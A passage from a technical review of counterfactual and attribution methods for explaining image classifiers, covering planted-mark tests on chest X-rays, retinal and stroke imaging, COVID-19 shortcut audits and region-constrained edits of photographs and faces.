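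Measuring real Kenyon synapses would be more conclusive, as it was for the cleft and the T-bar, and Funke Lab suggests a way to do it. A fly synapse can signal to several neurons at once, and synapses with longer clefts tend to signal to more neurons. The wiring diagram of the fly brain already records every connection, so researchers could count the receiving neurons at Kenyon synapses and compare the number with those at ordinary acetylcholine and dopamine synapses, without using the generator or the classifier.

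## Chest X-rays and retinal photographs: planted marks and small lesions

Explanations are easier to check on medical images than on fly synapses, where nobody knew beforehand what a correct explanation would look like. A researcher can plant a mark on X-rays and train a classifier to rely on it, or compare an explanation with a doctor's outline of a lesion. Several groups have run such checks, often subtracting the counterfactual from the original image to make a heatmap.

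### Three marks on an X-ray

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford Hospital. They planted one of three marks, each modelled on a real artefact:

- a small hospital tag in the lower left corner
- bright vertical lines, like those that foreign material in an X-ray machine can cause
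- a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the picture

There were five training sets for each mark, with the mark on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the diseased images and on none of the healthy ones. The test images were marked in the same proportion as the training images. The classifiers' AUC rose with that proportion and was almost 1 at 100 per cent, so the classifiers that relied most on the mark appeared to be the best.

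Sun and colleagues used five methods to explain a ResNet50. Three of them, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, are described earlier. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that passes only positive values back through the network, and Gifsplanation generates altered images. Sun and colleagues also tested Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation.

Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the mark's pixels that rank in the top 10 per cent of the image's pixels by attribution. A random heatmap would score about 0.1. Highlighting other areas does not lower the score, since the classifier may use other evidence too. The other measure is the correlation between an image's heatmaps with and without the mark. If the mark changes the decision, the heatmap should change as well, so a low correlation is better.

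Both measures use only images in which adding the mark changes the predicted class, up to 100 per test. In effect, the researchers judged each method against a counterfactual they had made by hand. This guarantees that the mark matters in every image they scored, but it also makes it questionable to expect a sensitivity of 0 from classifiers trained without marks, as they do. If the mark changed such a classifier's prediction, the classifier was responding to it somehow, and a heatmap that highlights it isn't clearly wrong.

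### How Gifsplanation works

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, wanted a method that would work with any existing classifier and avoid the difficulties of training a GAN. It needs only an autoencoder, trained separately on X-rays. Starting from the X-ray's latent vector $z$, the method computes the gradient of the predicted probability of disease, $f$, moves $z$ in that direction, and decodes the result with the decoder $G$:

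$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda \, \frac{\partial f(G(z))}{\partial z} \qquad\qquad x'_\lambda = G(z_\lambda)$$

In this method, called the latent shift, a negative $\lambda$ makes the disease less apparent and a positive one exaggerates it. The program chooses a range of $\lambda$ that takes the prediction from a 30 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise, and joins the pictures into a short animation. A 30 per cent fall may not change the decision, so some of these animations contain no counterfactual in the strict sense.

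The method computes the gradient once and then follows a straight line. This makes it fast and avoids a long search that could get stuck, but the line is useful only while the first gradient still gives a good direction.

To make a heatmap, Cohen and colleagues take the largest change at each pixel:

$$h_i = \max_\lambda \big| x'_{\lambda,i} - x'_{0,i} \big|$$

They subtract the autoencoder's unshifted reconstruction $x'_0$, not the original X-ray. Otherwise the heatmap would also highlight everything that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

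But the explanation also lacks whatever the autoencoder drops. When Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays through it without shifting the latent vector, the predicted probability of disease fell by an average of 0.12 in diseased images and 0.04 in healthy ones, apparently because the reconstruction had lost some of the evidence. A smaller latent vector lost details such as the ribs, while a larger one produced spotty changes that didn't clearly alter the disease.

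They also compared the heatmaps with doctors' outlines, using intersection over union (the area two regions share, divided by the total area they cover). For enlarged hearts, a classifier trained on seven datasets scored 0.33 with Gifsplanation and between 0.27 and 0.35 with three gradient methods. For collapsed lungs, every method scored 0.03 or less, although the classifier's AUC was 0.78. One radiologist who viewed the explanations suspected that the classifier was detecting the chest tube used to treat the condition.

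### Which methods found the marks

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal in the 2023 test. SHAP did extremely well on the hospital tag but poorly on the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the way SHAP divides the image into patches, since one patch can cover a small tag completely. A thin line crosses many patches without filling any of them, so the surrounding tissue probably dilutes its attribution. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could interpret.

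The gradient methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the classifier had learned to rely on the mark. This fits a check by Cohen and colleagues, who randomised a network's weights layer by layer and found that Guided Backpropagation produced very similar maps even after they had reset much of the network. Gifsplanation's maps changed faster than those of the other methods they compared.

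Sun and colleagues plot Gifsplanation's scores but don't discuss them, and they recommend SHAP for checking an existing classifier. Gifsplanation's autoencoder may be part of the reason. They used each method's default settings, so the autoencoder had probably not been trained on images with the planted marks, and a mark it can't reproduce won't appear in the difference image.

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, reports numbers for all six methods, though on ordinary X-rays. It arranges explanations in groups of four, one from a diseased image and three from healthy images. Class sensitivity is the share of a group's total attribution that belongs to the diseased image, so chance is 0.25. Disease sensitivity is the share of an image's attribution that falls inside the doctors' outline of the disease. Each cell gives class sensitivity, then disease sensitivity.

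| Method | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.303 / 0.175 | 0.263 / 0.176 | 0.267 / 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.191 / 0.192 | 0.225 / 0.125 | 0.176 / 0.061 |
| LIME | 0.254 / 0.103 | 0.229 / 0.122 | 0.252 / 0.031 |
| SHAP | 0.351 / 0.219 | 0.434 / 0.278 | 0.306 / 0.067 |
| Gifsplanation | 0.300 / 0.191 | 0.688 / 0.178 | 0.317 / 0.052 |
| Attri-Net | 0.684 / 0.207 | 0.951 / 0.158 | 0.862 / 0.075 |

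Gifsplanation distinguishes diseased from healthy images better than SHAP on ChestX-ray8 and about as well on VinDr-CXR, but SHAP locates the disease slightly better on all three datasets. Attri-Net scores by far the highest on class sensitivity but locates disease no better than SHAP.

### Attri-Net

Attri-Net is itself a combination of counterfactuals and attribution. For each disease $c$, a generator produces a map $M_c(x)$ of changes to add to the X-ray, so that the result

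$$\hat{x} = x + M_c(x)$$

looks like an X-ray without the disease. A discriminator compares these images with real X-rays of patients who don't have it, as in a GAN. If the patient has the disease, the map should contain large changes, and if not, it should be nearly blank.

The map is then the only input to the classifier. Attri-Net averages it over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which reduces a picture of 320 by 320 pixels to 100 numbers, and a logistic regression turns these into a probability:

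$$p(y_c \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, S(M_c(x))_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the averaging, $w_{ij}$ the weight of each block, and $\sigma$ the function that converts a sum into a probability. Multiplying the map by the weights gives the heatmap. This explains the last step exactly, but nothing explains why the generator, a deep network, makes those changes.

Attri-Net's training also gives it an advantage on class sensitivity, which is higher when the maps for healthy images are small. The training penalises the total size of the maps, twice as heavily for healthy images as for diseased ones. When Sun and colleagues added this penalty on ChestX-ray8, class sensitivity rose from 0.665 to 0.954, while disease sensitivity fell from 0.211 to 0.178.

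A more basic problem with the comparison is that Attri-Net's maps explain Attri-Net, while the other methods explain a ResNet50. The two classifiers are about equally accurate on CheXpert (AUCs of 0.873 and 0.875), but they may use different evidence. In the 2023 test, SHAP tended to highlight only the planted mark, while Attri-Net also highlighted the heart. The ResNet50 may have ignored the heart, or SHAP may have failed to show that the network used it. A hospital that already has a ResNet50 can't use Attri-Net to find out what that network relies on.

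Attri-Net can also summarise a whole dataset, because it learns an average map for each class. In 2024 Sun and colleagues put the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the X-rays with enlarged hearts and on no others. In the average map for that class, 74.7 per cent of the tag's pixels were among the top tenth, and the text was readable. The text also appeared faintly in the map for fluid in the lungs, which often occurs together with an enlarged heart.

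They then retrained Attri-Net with a penalty on any attribution outside the centre of the picture, and the tag's score dropped to 0.002. They take this as evidence that the classifier depended less on the tag. It probably did, but the penalty acts directly on the attribution map. In principle, a generator could detect the tag but change pixels over the heart, and the map would not show the shortcut. A better test would be to remove the tag from the test images and check whether the predictions change.

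### Lesions in the retina

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. In photographs it appears as small bleeds, bulges in the vessels and yellowish deposits. Each lesion is a localised cue, but the lesions are often scattered over the whole retina.

Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, found that gradient-based heatmaps of an ordinary network largely missed the lesions. They say this is because such maps sometimes highlight only fine detail, diseased or not, and because a network can classify a disease without learning every sign of it.

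To combine the clearer gradients of an adversarially robust network with the accuracy of a plain one, Boreiko and colleagues trained a ResNet50 of each kind and averaged their predicted probabilities. To generate a counterfactual for this ensemble, they fix how far the image may change and maximise the probability of the target class $k$:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon} \log p(k \mid x)$$

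This reverses the usual search, which fixes the decision and minimises the distance. It uses no generative model, so the picture can't contain features added by one. The norm $p$ controls how the changes spread. With $p = 1.5$ they were sparse and looked like a cartoon, and with $p = 4$ they looked more natural.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on two public datasets, Kaggle and Messidor. The last three rows give the overlap between heatmaps and expert outlines in 41 other photographs.

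| | Plain | Robust | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Kaggle | 89.5 | 78.4 | 89.7 |
| Balanced accuracy, Kaggle | 85.8 | 71.6 | 85.2 |
| Accuracy, Messidor | 89.5 | 66.1 | 87.9 |
| Accuracy under attack, Kaggle | 15.2 | 66.6 | 19.4 |
| Overlap, Guided Backpropagation | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Overlap, integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Overlap, counterfactual difference | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

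The ensemble is nearly as accurate as the plain network, even under attack, and has better heatmaps. But its heatmaps score exactly the same as the robust network's, which suggests that its decisions come mostly from the plain network and its explanations mostly from the robust one. When the plain network is very confident, its probability hardly changes with the image, so most of the ensemble's gradient comes from the robust network. The heatmaps may therefore explain the robust network, which would often have classified the image differently.

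Boreiko and colleagues call their counterfactuals "complementary" to heatmaps. The overlap scores don't support this, because the difference images do slightly worse than the existing methods on the same task. The researchers argue that counterfactuals can gradually turn one class into the other, which a heatmap can't do. In their example, the search for a healthy version smoothed out the lesions but left an artefact near the optic nerve unchanged, which suggests that the classifier wasn't using the artefact. This is useful, but it comes from a few selected pictures, and the researchers didn't test whether someone with both explanations learns more than someone with only one.

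The search also often made healthy versions by covering lesions with obviously artificial blood vessels. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) fixed this with the diffusion method of Augustin and colleagues, including its robust second classifier. Six ophthalmologists and four AI specialists tried to pick out the generated picture from a set of three. They succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time with the new images, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. With the older images, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4 per cent of the time.

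Some realistic images failed to change the classifier's decision. At the setting Ilanchezian and colleagues preferred, the search failed to turn 1.4 per cent of healthy photographs into diseased ones and 14 per cent of diseased photographs into healthy ones. A stronger distance penalty raised these failure rates to 4.1 and 27 per cent. The asymmetry makes sense if a few lesions are enough for a diagnosis, because the search can then make a healthy retina diseased by adding a few, but has to remove nearly all of them to make a diseased retina healthy. Similarly, it had to remove both the beak and the wing bar from the bird that either cue could identify. Weakening the penalty enough to remove the lesions also changed the healthy blood vessels.

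The generator also did poorly on rare classes. For a classifier with five grades of disease, it could produce convincing mild and moderate cases, but when the target was one of the two most severe grades, the classifier assigned that grade a probability below 0.25. Only 480 of the 46,921 photographs in the main training set showed those two grades.

### Unclear strokes

Fontanella, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions*, used Gifsplanation on brain CT scans. They trained a network on scans that experts had labelled without outlining the lesions. For 72 per cent of test scans, it correctly identified whether there was a lesion on the left, the right, both sides or neither. To explain a detected lesion, they altered the scan until the lesion's predicted probability fell below 0.01, subtracted the result from the original,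 and displayed the 1 per cent of points that had changed most.

In one example with a clear lesion, the heatmap highlighted it. In another, the lesion was less clear and the heatmap was vaguer. Fontanella and colleagues think this is because the network was less certain of the location. If they are right, doctors could take a vague map as a sign not to rely on it. In support of this interpretation, the network correctly classified only 49 per cent of scans with small lesions, compared with 80 per cent of scans with large ones. But an autoencoder that draws faint lesions badly would also produce a vague difference image. Two examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the scans had no lesion outlines to score the maps against.

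### Auditing COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers and audited them with heatmaps and generated images.

The training data almost guaranteed a spurious cue. In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, all 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and the 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. Any feature that identified the source therefore predicted the label perfectly. When tested on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

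The heatmaps came from expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here real X-rays from patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the shoulders.

The generated images came from cycle-GANs trained, without the classifier, to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and back. The generators made the lungs more opaque to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it. This change matches what radiologists look for, and a heatmap could not have shown it. The generators also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness at the borders. As with the fly synapses, the generated images alone could not show which of these differences the classifier used.

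DeGrave and colleagues tried to close that gap by classifying the generated images. The networks reliably assigned them to the new class, so the team concluded that the cycle-GANs had altered most of the features the networks used. This doesn't quite follow, because changing a few strong features, such as the side markers, might be enough to flip the decision.

They therefore edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, far larger changes than almost any random swap produced. A fall of 5.63 would reduce a probability of 0.99 to about 0.26. Moving the shoulders of another X-ray to the top of the picture, where they usually appear in the positive images, raised the log-odds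 by 6.57.

The heatmaps and generated images helped decide what to edit, but the evidence for these spurious cues comes from the edits. The audit also found that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so a classifier that relied on position could still do well on the second.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

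Experts have to review large numbers of heatmaps by hand to find a shortcut, as *RoentMod* (2025) points out. It would be easier if a program could use the heatmaps to identify wrong predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 25,554 X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi.

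Anatomical enrichment is the share of the attribution that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the picture the chest covers. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors to detect. But adding the enrichment of Grad-CAM maps to the network's confidence never improved the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011.

For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it made detection worse. At the original hospital, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common for wrong predictions, but in Hanoi they were more common for correct ones. Keeping only the more confident half of the network's positive findings in Hanoi reduced false alarms from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced them to 50.3 per cent.

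Enrichment is a crude measure because it would detect attribution on a side marker at the edge of the picture but not on a chest tube, which lies over the chest. The maps were also imprecise. On the Stanford X-rays, the highest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5 per cent of findings, compared with 88.8 per cent for points that other radiologists had marked. The results varied with the finding. The same network's maps hit 96.4 per cent of enlarged hearts at the original hospital, but 5.3 per cent of thickened lung linings in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues did not test counterfactuals.

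Newer generators let researchers choose which attribute of an image to change. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built RadCF, which converts an X-ray into noise and then back into an image with one attribute changed, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. If the classifier's diagnosis changes when only the beam direction does, the classifier must be using a spurious cue. They report that researchers can use such images to detect shortcuts and help reduce them.

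This test works only if the edit doesn't change the disease. When RadCF changed the direction of the beam, a separate network recognised the new direction in 99.6 per cent of images, but it recovered the original label for fluid around the lungs in only 72.6 per cent. Some of those errors may be the checking network's own mistakes. But if the edit had altered the fluid, a changed diagnosis would be correct, and the researcher would mistake it for evidence of a shortcut.

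## Photographs and faces: attribution used before and after an edit

Counterfactuals of everyday photographs often change several things at once, as RadCF's X-rays sometimes did. Researchers have used attribution to deal with this either before or after the edit. Some first choose a region, often from a heatmap, and restrict the edit to it. Others let the edit change anything and then score how much each named feature changed, such as grey hair or make-up.

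### Too many changes at once

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, start with a photograph of a jay. An existing method edits it until the classifier's label changes to "bulbul", another bird. But the edit alters the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, and any of these could have changed the decision. A viewer who already believes that the network recognises birds by their heads will probably notice the new head and take it as support for that belief, which Sobieski and colleagues call confirmation bias.

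They avoid it by requiring the counterfactual $x'$ to match the original $x$ everywhere outside a chosen region:

$$f(x') = \text{target class} \quad \text{and} \quad (1 - R) \odot x' = (1 - R) \odot x$$

Here $f(x')$ is the predicted class, $R$ is a mask equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. ACE also uses a mask but computes it from its own adversarial attack. Sobieski and colleagues fix the region before the search starts, and it can come from a heatmap, a program that outlines objects, or a person with a digital brush.

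For the jay, they made one counterfactual that changed only the head and another that changed only the body. Both changed the answer to "bulbul". They write that a viewer can now be certain which features the new decision is based on. This is true in that nothing else in the picture changed, but they are more cautious in their appendix. A red eye on the new head might matter only in combination with something already in the photograph, just as the beak matters only in combination with the wing bar for the network that needs both.

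### Choosing the region and filling it

By default, Sobieski and colleagues choose the region with integrated gradients, which scores each pixel. Keeping only the highest-scoring pixels gives scattered dots, so they divide the picture into square cells, add up the absolute scores in each, and keep the top cells until they cover a set share of the picture. In a photograph of a squirrel, the top 5 per cent covers the head. Because the sums use absolute scores, the region can also include evidence against the predicted class.

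An image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion model, then fills the region. It learns to turn a picture with a hole into a complete one, so it starts from the rest of the photograph instead of pure noise. This gives the classifier something close to a normal image to work with from the first step.

The hole starts as a mixture of noise and the original content. At each of 100 steps, the model estimates the finished picture, the classifier scores that estimate, and the program uses the gradient of the target class to shift the hole's content slightly towards that class. The gradients vary widely between steps, so the program smooths them and divides them by the size of the first one. It uses no distance penalty, because limiting the edit to the hole and starting with some of the original content already keep the result close to the photograph.

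Sobieski and colleagues tested these refinements by turning zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and back. They measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. Applying the classifier directly to the noisy picture gave an FID of 46.4. Applying it to an estimate of the finished picture reduced the FID to 27.5, and adding the other refinements reduced it to 16.1.

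### Results on ImageNet and faces

The main test used a ResNet50 and three pairs of ImageNet classes, with about 2,000 photographs per pair. Each cell below gives the flip rate in per cent, then a sparsity score called COUT. To compute COUT, a program copies the changed pixels into the original photograph, largest changes first, and tracks the probabilities of both classes. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the first few pixels are enough to change the decision.

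| Method | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.0 / −0.31 | 0.0 / −0.16 | 0.0 / −0.05 |
| FastDiME | 14.0 / −0.44 | 18.0 / −0.11 | 20.0 / 0.01 |
| ACE | 81.0 / −0.25 | 95.0 / 0.12 | 97.0 / 0.34 |
| Augustin and colleagues | 57.8 / −0.21 | 99.0 / 0.49 | 98.5 / 0.60 |
| *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* | 88.0 / −0.06 | 100 / 0.51 | 99.0 / 0.52 |
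| Region of 10 per cent | 94.7 / 0.74 | 100 / 0.92 | 100 / 0.92 |
| Region of 30 per cent | 99.7 / 0.70 | 100 / 0.79 | 100 / 0.82 |

The region-constrained method is the only one with a positive sparsity score on zebras and sorrels. Sobieski and colleagues adapted DiME and FastDiME to ImageNet themselves, so the results for those two methods may understate what they can do. The region-constrained method also has the best FID on all three pairs, but Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that keeping most of the original pixels tends to improve FID.

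On CelebA faces, the flip rate was 99.8 per cent for smiling and 99.3 per cent for age. Smile edits changed an average of 2.24 of the 40 labelled attributes, fewer than with ACE (2.94) or DiME (3.72).

In a small user study, 13 of 15 people with a background in machine learning found the region-constrained explanations more useful than ordinary ones. One reason they gave was that the changes agreed better with human intuition. Someone with confirmation bias would give the same answer, so the study is poor evidence that the method prevents confirmation bias. The examples also came from the paper's figures, which tend to show a method at its best.

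### How much the heatmap contributes

Sobieski and colleagues repeated the zebra test with regions from different sources. The heatmap regions in this table cover 20 per cent of the picture.

| Source of the region | Flip rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 98.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4 |
| LRP | 93.6 |
| LIME | 88.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 87.1 |
| Hiding one patch at a time | 86.0 |
| Random strokes over 10 to 20 per cent of the picture | 87.6 |
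| Random strokes over 20 to 30 per cent | 92.2 |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9 |

Regions from Grad-CAM were no better than random strokes at flipping the classifier's prediction, partly because strokes spread across the picture and touch many parts of the animal, while a Grad-CAM region is usually one compact blob. But this result also means that a high flip rate doesn't show that the heatmap found the evidence the classifier was using.

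In another experiment, Sobieski and colleagues set the highest integrated gradients scores to zero before choosing a region covering 10 per cent of the image. When they did this for the top tenth of the pixels, the flip rate for zebras and sorrels fell only from 94.7 to 91.6 per cent. When they did it for the top 70 per cent, the rate was still 79.2 per cent for that pair and about 95 per cent for the other two. The region consists of whole cells, so it may have included some of the zeroed pixels, but most of it must have been fairly unimportant according to the heatmap.

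This is probably because the generator can add evidence for the new class almost anywhere. In one of the paper's examples, it replaces a cauliflower with a Maltese dog. Such an edit shows that the new content is sufficient for the new class, but not that the old content was necessary for the old one. The same applies when a person chooses the region to edit. Giving a cat either a tiger's paws or a tiger's snout changed the classifier's answer to "tiger", so either feature was sufficient in that photograph.

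Some of the flips could also be adversarial. With the same settings, the method changed the decision of an adversarially robust ResNet50 on only 36.2 per cent of zebra and sorrel photographs. Sobieski and colleagues think tuning the settings for this network would help. They may be right, but the fillings could also contain patterns that fool ordinary networks and not robust ones. Testing the counterfactuals on a second ordinary network, as Bender and colleagues did, would help settle this.

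### Swapping patches within the animal

In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) use a heatmap to speed up the method of Goyal and colleagues, which swaps cells between two photographs. A later version of that method takes cells from many photographs of the target class. With a 7 by 7 grid and 20 such photographs, each edit would have 48,020 possible swaps, and many of them would put a piece of sky or branch into the picture.

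Their method, WSAE-Net, narrows the choice as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap of the original photograph with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.
2. Outline the animal with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and set the heatmap to zero outside the outline.
3. Rank the remaining cells and keep the top ones, up to half of the total weight.
4. In the photographs of the target class, consider only cells inside the animal.
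5. Keep the 20 per cent of pairs whose contents are most similar, such as a wing and a wing, and try these swaps until the decision changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds. The datasets mark body parts such as the beak with keypoints. These are the results for birds with a ResNet50.

| | Goyal and colleagues | Later version with many photographs | WSAE-Net |
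|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps needed | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Both cells contain a body part, per cent | 50.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Both contain the same part, per cent | 6.8 | 30.2 | 29.1 |

WSAE-Net is slightly better than the later version on the first two measures and slightly worse on the third. Its small lead in finding body parts is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues outlined the animals by prompting Segment Anything with the same keypoints they used to score the swaps.

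The gain in speed is more convincing. Keeping only the cells that made up to half of the total weight, instead of all of them, reduced the time per counterfactual from 6.1 to 2.4 seconds, and the method still produced all 4,407 counterfactuals. With a limit of one tenth, it produced only 2,413 for the same classifier and photographs, so relying too heavily on the heatmap eliminated 45 per cent of the explanations.

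Keeping edits inside the animal's outline has another drawback, which the experiments don't measure. WSAE-Net never changes the background, so it can't show when a network recognises gulls partly by the sea behind them. Zhang and colleagues present the restriction as a way to make explanations easier to understand, but it also hides any spurious cue outside the animal, including the photographer's watermark that exposed the Clever Hans classifier of horses.

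### Borrowing evidence from another patient

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to any use of generative models. They argue that a generated picture explains one opaque network with another, which makes it hard to tell which network caused a strange edit. Their method uses only the classifier and a collection of images that it has classified as diseased.

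Before any search, a program called ReX explains the classifier's decision on each diseased image. It divides the image into four parts, blacks out different combinations, and records which combinations leave the decision unchanged. It then subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process from new random divisions. It uses the results to rank the pixels, then extracts a small set that is enough to produce the same decision on a black background. For an explanation to be "complete", removing those pixels from the original image must also change the decision.

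To explain an image classified as healthy, the method then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased image with the smallest Euclidean distance to it.
2. Take the pixels in that image's explanation and list their brightness values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position where the explanation was centred in the diseased one.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest value on the list, until the decision changes or the picture has moved too far from the original.
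5. If that fails, try a larger rectangle. If it succeeds, smooth the edges.

A doctor can also choose where to put the rectangle, which would let them test whether a change in a particular structure is enough for a diagnosis.

Kelly and colleagues tried the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had classified as negative, correctly or not. They counted a counterfactual as successful only if it stayed within a given distance of the original. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85 per cent of the brain scans within a perceptual distance of 0.25, and on 67 per cent of the skin images within 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model succeeded less often at these distances. Measured by pixel differences, every brain scan the GAN produced was further from its original than 99 per cent of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other.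 On the skin images, both generators succeeded more often than the new method when larger changes were allowed.

These results show that the edits are small, but small edits are also the most likely to be adversarial. Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit should expose a classifier that changes its diagnosis after a slight, medically meaningless alteration. This is reasonable, and in one example the method shows how little would have to change for the classifier to report a tumour it had missed. But they didn't test the edits on a second network or include a control that changed a random patch towards arbitrary values. We therefore can't tell how much the causal explanations contribute.

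The explanations also describe a different patient's image. The rectangle shows where the classifier found evidence in the nearest diseased scan, and that location may have little to do with the scan on the doctor's screen. The list of brightness values doesn't record how the pixels were arranged, so the method can brighten a patch but can't copy the shape or texture of a tumour.

### A dark patch in place of a darker picture

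Region constraints suit localised cues. For a distributed cue, they can produce an edit that changes the decision and still misleads the viewer. Take the earlier classifier that responds to overall brightness, with 10,000 pixels of weight 0.01. Without a constraint, the closest counterfactual darkens every pixel by 0.01. If the edit may change only a tenth of the picture, it has to produce the same effect with 1,000 pixels, so each must darken by 0.1:

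$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1 = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$$

The new edit is visible, at about 25 grey levels, but it looks like a dark patch, so a viewer would reasonably conclude that the classifier responds to something dark there. Its location is also arbitrary, because integrated gradients gives every cell the same score on an evenly grey picture. A larger region would help, but the generator used by Sobieski and colleagues performs worse once the region covers more than about 40 to 45 per cent of the picture.

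The same thing could happen on the tissue slides, where the classifier relies on stain colour. A region-constrained edit might recolour one corner of the slide, and the viewer might look for a tumour there. None of these three studies used a dataset with a planted distributed cue, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Scoring what changed

Attribution applied after the edit does not limit where the picture can change. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker first run the latent-space search described earlier, then describe the result with importance scores for named features, which they call attributes.

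For each attribute $a$, such as lipstick or dark hair, they train a small model $g_a$ that estimates from an image whether the attribute is present. The score is the change in that estimate between the original and the counterfactual:

$$\phi_a = g_a(x') - g_a(x)$$

For a numerical attribute, such as the angle of the head, they divide by its range. Training a separate deep network for every attribute would take a lot of computation, so each $g_a$ is a logistic regression on the latent vector that the search already uses.

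In one of their examples, the classifier judges whether a face is young, and the counterfactual makes a woman look older by whitening her hair and reducing her make-up. These changes aren't confined to one place, so a heatmap of the altered pixels might cover much of her head without explaining what happened there. The attribute scores measure how much each attribute changed. If the estimate for make-up falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the estimate for glasses stays at 0.1, make-up scores −0.6 and glasses 0.

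The scores can also be combined over many images to describe the classifier as a whole. Adding them directly would not work, since some edits make people look older and others younger, and the changes would partly cancel out. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore reverse the sign whenever the edit lowers the classifier's output:

$$\psi_a = \sum_i s_i \, \phi_a(x_i, x'_i), \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the edit raises the output} \\ -1 & \text{if it lowers the output} \end{cases}$$

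The woman's edit lowers the output for "young", so the sign of her −0.6 for make-up is reversed, and the resulting +0.6 counts as evidence that make-up is associated with "young". Across 100 CelebA faces, the attributes most strongly associated with "young" were make-up, lipstick, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows and less prominent cheekbones.

They also tested the search on MNIST, using an autoencoder with a 64-number latent vector. They stopped training the classifier early so that it would make some mistakes. In one case it read a 6 as a 0, and the search corrected this by lengthening the stroke at the top left. MNIST has no list of attributes, so this experiment tested only the edits, not the scores.

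The evidence for the method is mostly a set of examples that look right. Goldwasser and Hooker say they aimed for a method that was easy to implement, not for the best counterfactuals, and they didn't benchmark it widely. In three examples, the generator could not reproduce the face accurately, so the person's profile, eyes or hair changed before the search began.

A more basic limitation is that $\phi_a$ measures how much the picture changed, and its formula doesn't include the classifier. If the generator removes make-up whenever it makes a woman look older, make-up will get a high score even if the classifier ignores it. The difference image had the same weakness for images of fly synapses.

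### Changing one concept at a time

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, change a named concept in a picture and check whether the classifier's decision changes. Their framework has three parts: the classifier, a generator that redraws a face to match a list of concepts, and a causal model of how the concepts affect each other in the world. In the causal model for age, being old makes grey hair and glasses more likely.

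Their score is the probability that changing a concept would be sufficient to change the decision. To compute it for a woman whom the classifier calls young, they change "young" to "old" and consider the four possible combinations of grey hair and glasses:

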